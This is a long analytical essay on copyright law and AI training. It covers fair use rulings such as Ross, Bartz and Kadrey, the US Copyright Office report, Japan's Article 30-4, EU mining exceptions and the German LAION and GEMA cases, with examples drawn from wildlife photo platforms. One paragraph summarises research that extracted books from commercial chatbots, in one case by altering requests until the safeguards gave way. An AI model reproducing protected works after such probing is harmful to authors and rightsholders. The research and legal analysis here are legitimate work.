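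The appeals court agreed with Bibas on the outcome of the fair use question but not on every factor. The table is based on Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* for his ruling and Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) for the appeal.

| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
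| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount taken | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

Ross mainly argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's, because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers and Ross had used them only to train a model. The judges accepted that this "intermediate step" was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build another tool for the same purpose, so the judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best.

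Ross relied on the Google Books decision and on cases about software. The judges answered that Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In the software cases, companies copied programs because they needed to reach parts that copyright does not protect, for example to make their own programs compatible. Ross did not need to copy, because it could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions, and the court said that ease does not justify copying.

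Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That figure covers roughly all the headnotes in the lawsuit, and the 2,243 the court was considering are about 0.008%. This did not persuade the judges, because each headnote was a complete work and Ross had not needed any of them.

This disagreement over the amount taken weakens the theory of non-expressive use. Bibas had counted it in Ross's favor that the public never saw the headnotes. The appeals court instead asked whether Ross had needed to copy them, so hiding the copied text from users hardly helped Ross.

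Market harm was easier to decide, because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw and had won some of its customers. Ross argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI, but these arguments did not change the outcome. Ross's conduct did not help its case either. Brinsa recounts that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and that one employee had posed as a solo lawyer to ask about an account.

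### Was the court right about purpose?

The outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the purpose of the use. Described broadly, Westlaw's headnotes and Ross's search engine both help lawyers find relevant law, but described narrowly, Ross used the headnotes to teach a program which passages answer which questions. If courts may always choose the broader description, a developer can rarely win, because most commercial products share some broad purpose with the works used to build them.

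The court's choice is supported by *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court looked at purpose in much the same way. Warhol had made a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince from a photo by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The portrait looked different from the photo, but both were pictures of Prince for use in magazine stories about him, and the foundation lost on the purpose factor. The Court gave more weight to how the public uses the finished work than to how Warhol had changed the photo to make it.

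The Third Circuit also did not need a very abstract description to find a shared purpose, because lawyers were choosing between Westlaw and Ross for the same work, and Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search feature on the headnotes. Cases where the products overlap less will be more difficult, and Sag's objection still has force there. A court that gives almost no weight to what users see can end up treating a tool that shows users none of the original the same way as one that reprints it.

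### Reactions and the Supreme Court

In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objected to both parts of the decision, writing in the full title that the court "gets merger wrong and does a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would also give their author control of the idea. For example, an editor has little room for originality in a headnote stating that a contract for the sale of land must be in writing. The Third Circuit answered that editors also decide which points to summarise and how much context each one needs.

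In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published on the website of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) warned developers of generative models, which the decision did not cover. Madigan argued that if training does so little to support a fair use defense when the model displays none of the copied text, it is hard to see why it should do more when the model writes text that can compete with the original.

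But there are reasons to think Ross was an unusually weak defendant. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's product competed with the plaintiff's more directly than the generative models in other lawsuits do. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has a different purpose from any one book in its training data. On the other hand, headnotes are less creative than novels, which should have made copying them easier to defend. The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases very soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

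Ross asked for more time to seek a rehearing before the full court (PayAuthors, 2026, *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing*). In its petition, it argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, 2026, and Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of the cases it receives. If it declines this one, the ruling stands, and a trial is still needed on 19,544 headnotes.

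### What it means for photo platforms

The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in its own region, and the thumbnail cases still bind those in the western states, including California. A photo platform could face a lawsuit in either place, but the decisions do not conflict on the simplest case, a classifier that names the species in a photograph. Training such a model is probably still fair use, because photographers sell or share pictures for people to look at, and the species names do not replace the pictures.

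The case changes if the source is also an identification tool. Suppose a company sells a bird identification app with thousands of expertly labelled reference photos, and a rival copies the photos to train a model for a cheaper app. The rival's users see only species names, so the copying is non-expressive in Sag's sense. But both apps help people identify birds, and birdwatchers may switch from the original to the rival's. This is close to the situation in Ross, and a court that followed the Third Circuit would probably rule against the rival.

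A commercial app trained on iNaturalist's photos would be harder to judge. It might compete with iNaturalist, but contributors own the photos, whereas in Ross, Thomson Reuters owned both the headnotes and the service that was losing customers. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, and most contributors do not sell species identifications. iNaturalist itself could not sue for infringement of the photos, because it has only a non-exclusive licence to them. It would have to rely on its own rules, such as the clause against commercial training.

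A photographer could instead claim lost licence fees. Adobe pays Stock contributors for training and EyeEm licenses members' photos for it, so a market for such permission exists. Bibas counted this kind of loss even though the market for legal training data was only potential. The objection is that this reasoning is circular, because any unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee if we assume the owner was entitled to one. The HathiTrust court avoided this problem by disregarding lost fees for uses that do not substitute for the work. If other judges followed Bibas instead, lost fees could count as market harm even for a bird classifier that did photographers no other harm.

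Courts will probably also ask whether the developer needed the photos. Many photos of robins are licensed for reuse, so a company that trains on "all rights reserved" photos of robins may be doing so only for convenience. It would have a stronger justification for using such photos of a species that only a few people have ever photographed. The Third Circuit applied this test to a use it had already found barely transformative, and it might be more lenient with an ordinary classifier.

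Training on the remarks that identifiers write may be harder to defend as fair use than training on the photos. Like a headnote, a remark is a short expert explanation attached to a source that someone else produced. There are few ways to state the fact in the frog remark about a white stripe, but the writer still chose which feature to mention. If headnotes are original enough for copyright, many remarks probably are too. A rival that trained a predictive model on them to match photos with species would be copying explanations to do the same job.

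Platforms can often rely on contributors' permission, which is a simpler defence than fair use. It is uncertain whether iNaturalist's platform licence covers training. If it does, iNaturalist does not need fair use to defend against contributors' copyright claims; otherwise, it can still argue that its classifier is fair use. Outside developers do not have the platform licence, so they have to rely on each photo's public licence or on fair use.

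Permission is also more predictable than fair use. A developer can read a licence before it starts training, but has to wait for a court to decide whether its use was fair. Ross had been out of business for more than five years when the appeals court ruled. A developer can also raise both defences, as Turnitin did. The students had clicked "I agree" before submitting their essays, and the trial judge enforced that agreement. The appeals court decided that the copying was fair use, so it did not need to consider the agreement.

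## What changes in US law when the model generates new content?

Ross lost its case even though its users never saw a headnote. Users of a generative model see new text or pictures, which gives copyright owners more grounds for complaint. The output may copy a work from the training data. The weights may contain copies, which matters to anyone who distributes or downloads them. Even output that copies nothing may compete with the works the model was trained on.

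### How much do models memorise?

The best-known evidence on images is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which tested an early version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data, or 175 million images in all. Different starting noise should produce different images, so they looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same one. They found 94 close copies of training pictures by a strict numerical test, and 109 when they also judged by eye, which is about 3 in every 10,000 of the training pictures they tried.

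The rate for a typical photo should be lower, because the researchers chose pictures that appeared many times in the model's training data. But they also recovered three of the 500 most unusual pictures in the training data of Imagen, a Google model, and each of those three appeared there only once. The same approach recovered none from Stable Diffusion. A robin photo that appears on only one web page is therefore unlikely to be memorised, though nobody can rule it out. A photo that hundreds of sites have reused under a public licence is at greater risk.

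The more recent evidence is mostly about text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. The probabilities of the individual tokens multiply, so a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average to have an even chance of getting all 50 right. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met that standard for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, whereas a similarly large Llama model from 2023 met it for 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the newer model's figure was 0.13%.

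Anyone can run those models without filters, but most people use commercial products that have them. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four such products to continue a book, then repeatedly asked for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, without any trick to get past their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96%, but only after the researchers had tried many altered versions of the request until one worked. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took more attempts and stopped at 4%. All four models are now out of date, and few books are as widely copied as Harry Potter. Still, all but GPT-4.1 reproduced far more than the 16% of a book that researchers had pieced together from Google Books. The court in the Google Books case thought that even a block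 of that size, if coherent, would have raised a very different question.

### When are the weights a copy?

A model that can recite a book must contain it in some form. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks a model's weights infringe only if they have retained a substantial amount of protected expression from the work in dispute, so training on the work is not enough by itself.

Two judges in the federal trial court in northern California reached different results on claims that a generative model itself infringes copyright. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim by Kadrey and other writers that Llama was an unlawful adaptation of their books. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let visual artists proceed with a similar claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, even against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model, because they had plausibly alleged that the model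 contained copies of their pictures. Orrick did not think it mattered at that stage that the copies might exist only as mathematical representations.

Under this approach, the same weights can be a copy of one work but not of another. Llama 3.1 70B could plausibly be a copy of Harry Potter, but is unlikely to be a copy of *Sandman Slim*. A photographer would have to show that the model had retained a particular photo, usually by getting the model to reproduce it. That is impossible with a species classifier, which outputs only names. Even if the classifier's weights did retain something of the photo, the photographer would find this hard to prove and would be harmed little by it.

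### The Copyright Office's sliding scale

The Copyright Office's May 2025 report does not bind judges, but it is the fullest official account of how fair use might apply to generative AI. It starts from the principle that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Compiling a dataset, training a general model, training it further on a narrower collection and retrieving works to answer a question each need separate consideration, but always in light of the resulting product. One company's use of a collection of wildlife photos could therefore be fair while another company's use of the same collection is not.

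The Office treats transformativeness as a matter of degree. It thinks training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, because a detective novel in the collection has little in common with a model that can correct grammar. Training a model to make works for the same audience as the originals is "at best, modestly transformative". A model trained on sound recordings to make new recordings falls into this group, but the same model would be more transformative if it were meant to remove distortion from recordings. The least transformative example is a model trained further on images from an animated series so that it can draw the characters.

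The two audio examples differ in how the developer deploys the model. A language model can likewise work much like a classifier. The Office mentions that Anthropic advertises Claude for sorting customer support tickets, where the output need not contain any expression. Effective restrictions on what a model will produce can also make its training more transformative.

The Office rejects the argument that training is inherently non-expressive. Language models learn how writers choose and arrange words, which is the essence of written expression. Developers of image models could train on pictures from security cameras or cars that photograph streets, but they often choose attractive stock photos instead, which suggests that they want the photographers' artistry as well as information about the world. For wildlife, the equivalent of security camera pictures would be those from motion-triggered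 trail cameras, which are plentiful but dull.

It also rejects the comparison with human learning. Students may not copy a whole library for their own education, and people's memory of what they read is imperfect, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create new work at superhuman speed.

The Copyright Office finds it harder to justify copying whole works for a generative model than for a search engine, but it accepts that general models may need to train on large numbers of whole works. If the purpose is transformative and good safeguards keep the copied material from users, the amount copied may not count against the developer.

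The Copyright Office's approach to lost licence fees favours professionals over ordinary contributors. Stock agencies and record companies own large, well-organised catalogues, and AI developers already pay for them. Personal photos, reviews and comments belong to millions of people who never meant to sell them. The Office reasons that where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the fourth fair use factor may favour the developer. A platform could overcome these obstacles by licensing its members' work collectively, as EyeEm does, but it would need their authorisation.

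The Copyright Office declined to predict the outcome of particular cases. It expects noncommercial research to be fair use if the outputs don't reproduce any of the works used. It does not expect fair use to cover a developer that copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material when it could reasonably have bought a licence.

### Two judges, two days apart

In June 2025, two judges in the northern California court each ruled for the developer on the question of training generative models, but they disagreed sharply about why.

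In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept both sets in a central library and trained versions of Claude on selections from it. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered each use separately in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He ruled that scanning the printed books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for. Keeping the pirated books was not fair use, because Anthropic had stored them for any purpose that might come up, even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ruled that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative".

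Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the authors' books, and that Anthropic had chosen the books for the quality of their writing. Neither point changed the result, because the authors did not claim that Claude had ever shown a user a copy of their work. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if infringing text had reached users. The 2026 extraction study found that such filters can fail, at least when someone works hard to defeat them.

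Alsup also had to address the trial court's ruling against Ross. He pointed out that Ross's tool was non-generative and competed with another tool of the same kind. He thought a system that answered legal questions by writing new text would have a better claim to fair use. On this view, generation helps the developer because the new product is less like the original. The precedent he cited, *White v. West Publishing* (2014), gives him less support than he suggests, since it concerned searchable databases of lawyers' briefs, not software that wrote text.

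Two days later, Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided the rest of the fair use question in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), where thirteen authors had sued over Llama. He agreed that the training was highly transformative. Meta had also downloaded pirated books. Alsup had treated downloading as a separate use, but Chhabria judged it by its purpose, which was training.

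The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of their books, even in response to prompts designed to extract them, and he thought it circular to count lost fees for training as harm.

Chhabria thought the plaintiffs could have won by arguing that Llama might flood the market with competing books. But they "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", he wrote in a passage quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). He therefore ruled for Meta, but said he had not found its training lawful in general. According to Publishers Weekly, he wrote that the ruling showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments".

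| Question | *Bartz* (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes, highly | Yes, highly |
| How do pirated copies count? | Keeping them in a library is a separate, unfair use | Downloading them is part of the training use |
| Do competing new works count as harm? | No | Yes, and often decisively, if the authors prove it |
| Do lost fees for training count? | No | No |
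| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence presented |

*Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) points out that both judges tied their conclusions to the facts before them. Neither ruling binds another judge. Chhabria's view that training without permission will be illegal in most cases is also dicta, which means it was not necessary to decide the case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows these lawsuits.

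The dispute about competition matters a great deal for most contributed photos. The dispute about piracy matters less for them than for books, because anyone can look at the photos on a public page without paying.

### Can new pictures harm the market for old ones?

Market dilution can reduce a photographer's sales even when none of the generated pictures copies an existing one. Suppose a stock library has 10,000 robin pictures, 50 of them by one photographer, and customers buy 2,000 robin pictures a month. If they choose at random, the photographer sells 10 a month. If someone then adds 40,000 generated robin pictures and customers still buy 2,000 a month, the photographer's share of the collection falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and monthly sales fall to 2.

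The Copyright Office admits that counting market dilution as harm is "uncharted territory", but it thinks the statute allows it because the fourth fair use factor covers effects on the market without limiting them to those caused by copies. The Supreme Court has also told judges to consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Judge Chhabria relied on similar reasoning. He thought the effect of dilution would vary by type of work, and that it would be small for famous authors, whom readers seek out by name, but serious for newcomers, who might never get noticed.

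Opponents reply that copyright has never protected anyone from competition by original works. Meta told the Copyright Office that earlier courts had allowed copying that merely helped a company enter the market for the same type of work. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a generative model, unlike a schoolchild, can help one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

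Causation is a harder problem for the theory. A generator trained on millions of other robin photos would flood the library just as much without this photographer's 50. The Supreme Court's test partly addresses this, because a court can consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread and developers copied everybody's photos. But if developers could build an equally good generator entirely from licensed pictures, the photographer would lose the same sales and have no claim.

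There is also little good evidence so far. The Copyright Office's main real-world example is a man accused of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That reduced other musicians' royalties, but it is weak evidence of whether real listeners prefer generated music. For wildlife photos, the effect probably depends on why people buy them. A greetings card company may accept a generated robin, while a scientist or a field guide publisher needs a picture of a real bird.

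A species classifier cannot dilute the market for photos because it doesn't produce images. If courts accept market dilution as a harm, that will be the clearest legal difference between training a classifier and training an image generator.

### Cases since June 2025

Neither June ruling has settled the law. *Bartz* ended in a settlement of around $1.5 billion, which covers only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The settlement left Alsup's ruling on training in place, untested on appeal. Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* lists that case as still active, because Chhabria's ruling left other claims open, including one that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them. Law360's *IP Notebook* still describes dilution as an unsettled theory.

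Judges have let plaintiffs pursue claims about outputs. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York allowed authors to continue with a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels were too close to the originals. Stein now has to rule on fair use in the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI. In an October 2026 brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative, that a robust market for training licences exists, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

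In another case, music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright in song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing and complained that she could not get clear answers about which types of output were in dispute. Her difficulty shows that whether training is fair use can depend closely on what users later receive from the model.

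The lawsuits over pictures have moved more slowly. The artists in *Andersen* sued in January 2023. Orrick has postponed the hearing on summary judgment and on whether they can represent a larger group until September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Getty Images, the stock photo agency, sued Stability AI in Delaware in 2023, then dropped that case and filed a new one in northern California in August 2025.

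Film studios have sued Midjourney over its image generator. Midjourney has tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limits internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios answer that the decision still lets them sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). A classifier's developer does not normally face this problem, because users cannot ask a classifier to draw a cartoon character.

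The lawsuit closest to a photo contributor's situation may be EVOX Productions' suit over its car photos, which it licenses to customers. EVOX alleges that image generators were trained on about 104,000 of them. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late, and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)). Copyright does not protect a look by itself, but if a generator can supply pictures with the same look, customers may not need to license EVOX's.

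### Is generative training still non-expressive?

Sag and two other law professors, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, argued to the Copyright Office that it is. A generative model learns abstract patterns and associations and uses them to make something new, and copyright does not protect such abstractions. As long as the model does not pass the original expression on to the public, they see no important difference from earlier uses such as plagiarism detection. Memorisation is an exception that developers should try to prevent. Sag has argued elsewhere that developers have a legal and ethical duty to build models that learn general features and do not memorise particular works.

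Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that generative training is the exact opposite of non-expressive use. Charlesworth points out that search engines copied books and pictures to help people find them, whereas AI companies copy expression to produce more expression. Charlesworth also disputes the claim that developers discard the works after training, arguing that the model encodes them token by token and that its output continues to depend on them.

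The encoding argument goes too far if it means that every work survives in the weights. Stable Diffusion's weights are far too small to hold every training picture, and the extraction studies recovered large parts of some works and almost nothing of others. Dependence on training data does not set generative models apart, because a species classifier's output also depends on its training data.

Charlesworth's argument about purpose is stronger. Anthropic wanted well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well, and Alsup accepted evidence of this. A developer of a species classifier has no comparable interest in a photographer's artistry, because a badly composed photo that shows the right markings may be more useful than a beautiful silhouette. Even *Fair Learning*, in which Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey defend machine learning on copyrighted works in general, treats training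 a system to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande as a much tougher question.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sag asks whether the public receives the original expression, and Charlesworth asks whether the developer profits from it. Sag's question is closer to what copyright protects, since nobody owns a style or a pattern. But it leaves out competition from new works, the harm that most worries people who make pictures for a living. And after the appeals court's decision in Ross, a developer can lose even if the public doesn't receive the original expression.

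### One photo, two models

Suppose a photographer sells licences for a picture of a robin singing in the snow and also shows it on a public photo site. Two companies copy the picture without asking permission, one to train a commercial species identifier and the other to train a commercial image generator.

| Factor | Species identifier | Image generator | Does the factor move? |
|---|---|---|---|
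| Purpose | Names birds | Makes pictures, some of them for the same uses as the photo | Yes |
| Nature of the work | Creative and published | Creative and published | No |
| Amount | Whole photo, none of it shown to users | Whole photo, some of which users may see if the model memorised it | Somewhat |
| Market | No substitute for the photo, possibly a lost fee | Possible copies, dilution and a lost fee | Yes, the most |

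The first factor favours the identifier, because identifying birds is a different purpose from that of the robin photo. For the generator, the result depends on who applies the factor. Alsup would probably call the training transformative, since the model can make endless pictures unlike this one. The Copyright Office would look at how the model is used. If customers use it mainly to make wildlife pictures for cards and calendars, it shares the photo's purpose and is only modestly transformative. If the company uses the same model only to remove noise from microscope images, its fair use case is much stronger. Charging money counts about equally against the identifier's company and the generator's.

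The second factor is the same for both because the photo is the same. It slightly favours the photographer because they chose the moment, light and framing, though the photo's publication helps the companies a little.

Both companies copy the whole photo. The identifier shows none of it, and the generator probably won't either unless the photo is widely duplicated or very unusual. Good filters would bring the generator closer to the identifier on this factor. But a court that followed the Third Circuit might rule that this factor weighs against both companies because they did not need this particular photo.

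The two differ most clearly on the fourth factor. A generated picture of a robin can replace the photographer's picture on a card, while a list of species names cannot. The photographer would still need evidence of harm, such as a fall in licence sales after generated pictures entered the same stock library. Without it, the photographer could lose, as the plaintiffs did in *Kadrey*. The photographer could also claim lost training fees from either company, but courts disagree about whether to count such fees.

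The identifier has a good case for fair use, unless it competes with an identification tool that the photo was part of. The generator's case is uncertain and gets weaker if the model can reproduce the photo or if the company aims the model at the photographer's customers.

A platform licence could make fair use irrelevant. If the photo site trains both models itself and its licence covers that training, the training does not infringe, so a court has no need to weigh the four fair use factors. The photographer also loses the argument about market dilution, because US copyright law gives no independent right to be free of competition and dilution matters only when a developer needs fair use to excuse its copying.

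A narrower licence, such as one "to operate and improve the service", might cover only the identifier. The site would then need to rely on fair use only for the generator. Even a licence that clearly allowed generative training might not allow the site's customers to publish a near copy of the photo, so memorisation would remain a risk.

Outside companies can rely on the site's licence only if it lets the site pass its permission on to them. If the site sells that permission, those sales also give the photographer better evidence against companies that copied without paying, because a court that counts lost fees can look at what others paid.

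## Do laws outside the United States separate analysis from generation?

American judges can treat an identifier and an image generator differently because fair use lets them examine each product and its effects. Most other countries list the kinds of copying that need no permission, and a developer's project has to fit one of them. The UK (2014), Japan (2018) and the EU (2019) adopted text and data mining exceptions, which allow copying works for automated analysis under certain conditions. All three laws were adopted before image generators were in wide use, and none refers to a type of model.

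### Japan's enjoyment test

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act comes closest to separating analysis from generation in a statute. It lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. Reading a novel, listening to a song or looking at a photo for what it expresses counts as enjoyment. The article's examples of permitted uses are testing recording and similar technology, analysing data from large numbers of works, and computer processing in which no human perceives the expression. The article covers companies as well as researchers, and copyright owners cannot opt out. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

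This is close to Sag's idea of non-expressive use. A company that copies a robin photo to train a species classifier has no interest in anyone admiring the photo, so the copying easily qualifies. An image generator is a harder case, because a company may sell its pictures for people to enjoy. However, the article concerns enjoyment of the copied work, and someone who admires a generated robin is not enjoying the photographer's expression unless the new picture contains some of it.

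Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs took roughly this view in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, guidance that a government advisory committee completed in March 2024. Under the guidance, training a generative model normally counts as analysis, but the exception does not apply if the developer also has a purpose of enjoyment, even a secondary one. The main example is further training on a small collection of works so that the model will output their creative expression. For the same reason, the exception may not cover retrieval if a developer copies articles into a database so that a chatbot can repeat parts of them.

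Training a model to imitate a style is not enough to lose the exception. However, one artist's works may also share protected expression, such as a recurring character, and training a model to reproduce that expression would fall outside the exception. If a model often produces close copies, that can be evidence that its developer intended it to. A general image generator trained on millions of photos, including the robin, would normally qualify for the exception, but one fine-tuned on 300 pictures by a single wildlife photographer to reproduce their compositions would not. Japanese law therefore distinguishes more sharply between these two generators than between the first generator and a classifier.

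Training a classifier can also fail the test of unreasonable prejudice. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. If a nature organisation sold labelled bird photos to AI developers, a company that copied the collection without paying would be taking the product itself, whether it trained a classifier or a generative model.

The guidance does not bind judges. In August 2025 the newspapers Yomiuri Shimbun, Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo. Their complaints are about copying articles to answer users' questions, so they test the law on retrieval more directly than the law on training.

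### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the owners have expressly reserved that right. For works online, they must do so in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Both articles require lawful access to the works.

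A species classifier easily fits this definition, because its training looks for patterns that connect photos with names. Scholars disagree about whether generative training fits too. Supporters of a broad reading point out that generative training also extracts patterns and correlations, and that the definition does not restrict what a developer may do with them. The think tank CEPA reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, has insisted that the exception covers AI training. The European Parliament, however, has explored making developers pay for licences.

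Critics reply that the directive was meant to help people learn from works, not to help companies produce substitutes for them. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) also rejects the argument that training copies only the non-expressive parts of works. Part of the dispute concerns the three-step test, an international rule that allows copyright exceptions only in special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner. The scholar Martin Senftleben has warned against using this test as a back door to exclude generative training from the mining exceptions.

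The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of independent academics, thinks the exception can cover some of the operations involved in training a generative model, but not every stage from assembling a dataset to producing an image. Bonadio (2026) is more favourable to developers, arguing in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training a language model is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. That argument is weak when applied to the whole process, since developers copy works when they download and convert them. Bonadio's fallback argument, that Article 4 permits these copies unless the rightsholder has validly opted out, is stronger.

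### A photographer's picture in a training dataset

The first important European ruling on this question came from photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, a German nonprofit association. LAION compiled a dataset of over 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts that anyone can use to train generative AI. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that one of the images was Kneschke's, and that LAION had downloaded it from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading.

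Kneschke lost in September 2024. The Hamburg Regional Court accepted that LAION had copied the photo, but ruled that the research exception allowed it. The dataset was free and meant to help other researchers. The judges did not need to decide whether the general exception also applied, but they leaned towards accepting the agency's ban as a valid opt-out, even though it was written in ordinary language.

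In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). It relied on both exceptions. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, it disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out, ruling that a ban in natural language was not machine-readable. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest, because the case did not require the court to decide whether a finished generator may retain any of Kneschke's photo. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* describes how LAION downloaded the photo, analysed it and related it to a text description. Checking whether a picture matches its caption is a predictive task, although LAION was preparing material for generators.

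The opt-out matters more to people who upload photos to platforms. Kneschke's agency had opted out, and the appeal judges accepted that this could in principle protect him too. A contributor to a nature site cannot edit the site's code, so they may also depend on the platform to publish an opt-out that crawlers can read. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) notes that before this appeal, courts had barely discussed what makes an opt-out machine-readable, although they had consistently treated AI training as text and data mining.

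### When a model memorises songs

Munich judges have been stricter, because the cases before them involved models that reproduced protected works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both because its models had memorised the lyrics and because ChatGPT reproduced them.

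The court accepted that a developer could use the mining exception to assemble a training collection, but not to keep the lyrics in the model. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling mistakes a side effect of training for copying, stretches the meaning of reproduction and defeats the purpose of the exception. The objection has some force when memorisation leaves only a faint trace, but it is less convincing when a simple request retrieves the lyrics, because the songwriter has the same interest in controlling the copy whether or not OpenAI stored it deliberately.

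The same court developed its reasoning in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes a music generator. Suno had trained on millions of recordings, including six songs from GEMA's repertoire. When GEMA entered each song's lyrics and title with a style tag, Suno's product returned recognisable versions of the melodies. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that lyrics affect which syllables fall on stressed beats but do not determine a tune, since people could set the same words to entirely different music. The court concluded that the melodies must have been in the model, because nobody had supplied them.

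Suno answered that GEMA had tried some identical prompts up to 176 times. The court considered this irrelevant because repeating a prompt does not change the model or push it towards the song. That is a good answer to the suggestion that GEMA had steered the model, but the repeated attempts still show that a copy could be hard to obtain. Suno's site had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. If one in a thousand of them had tried such a prompt once, and one in 176 attempts had worked, about 12 people would have received the song.

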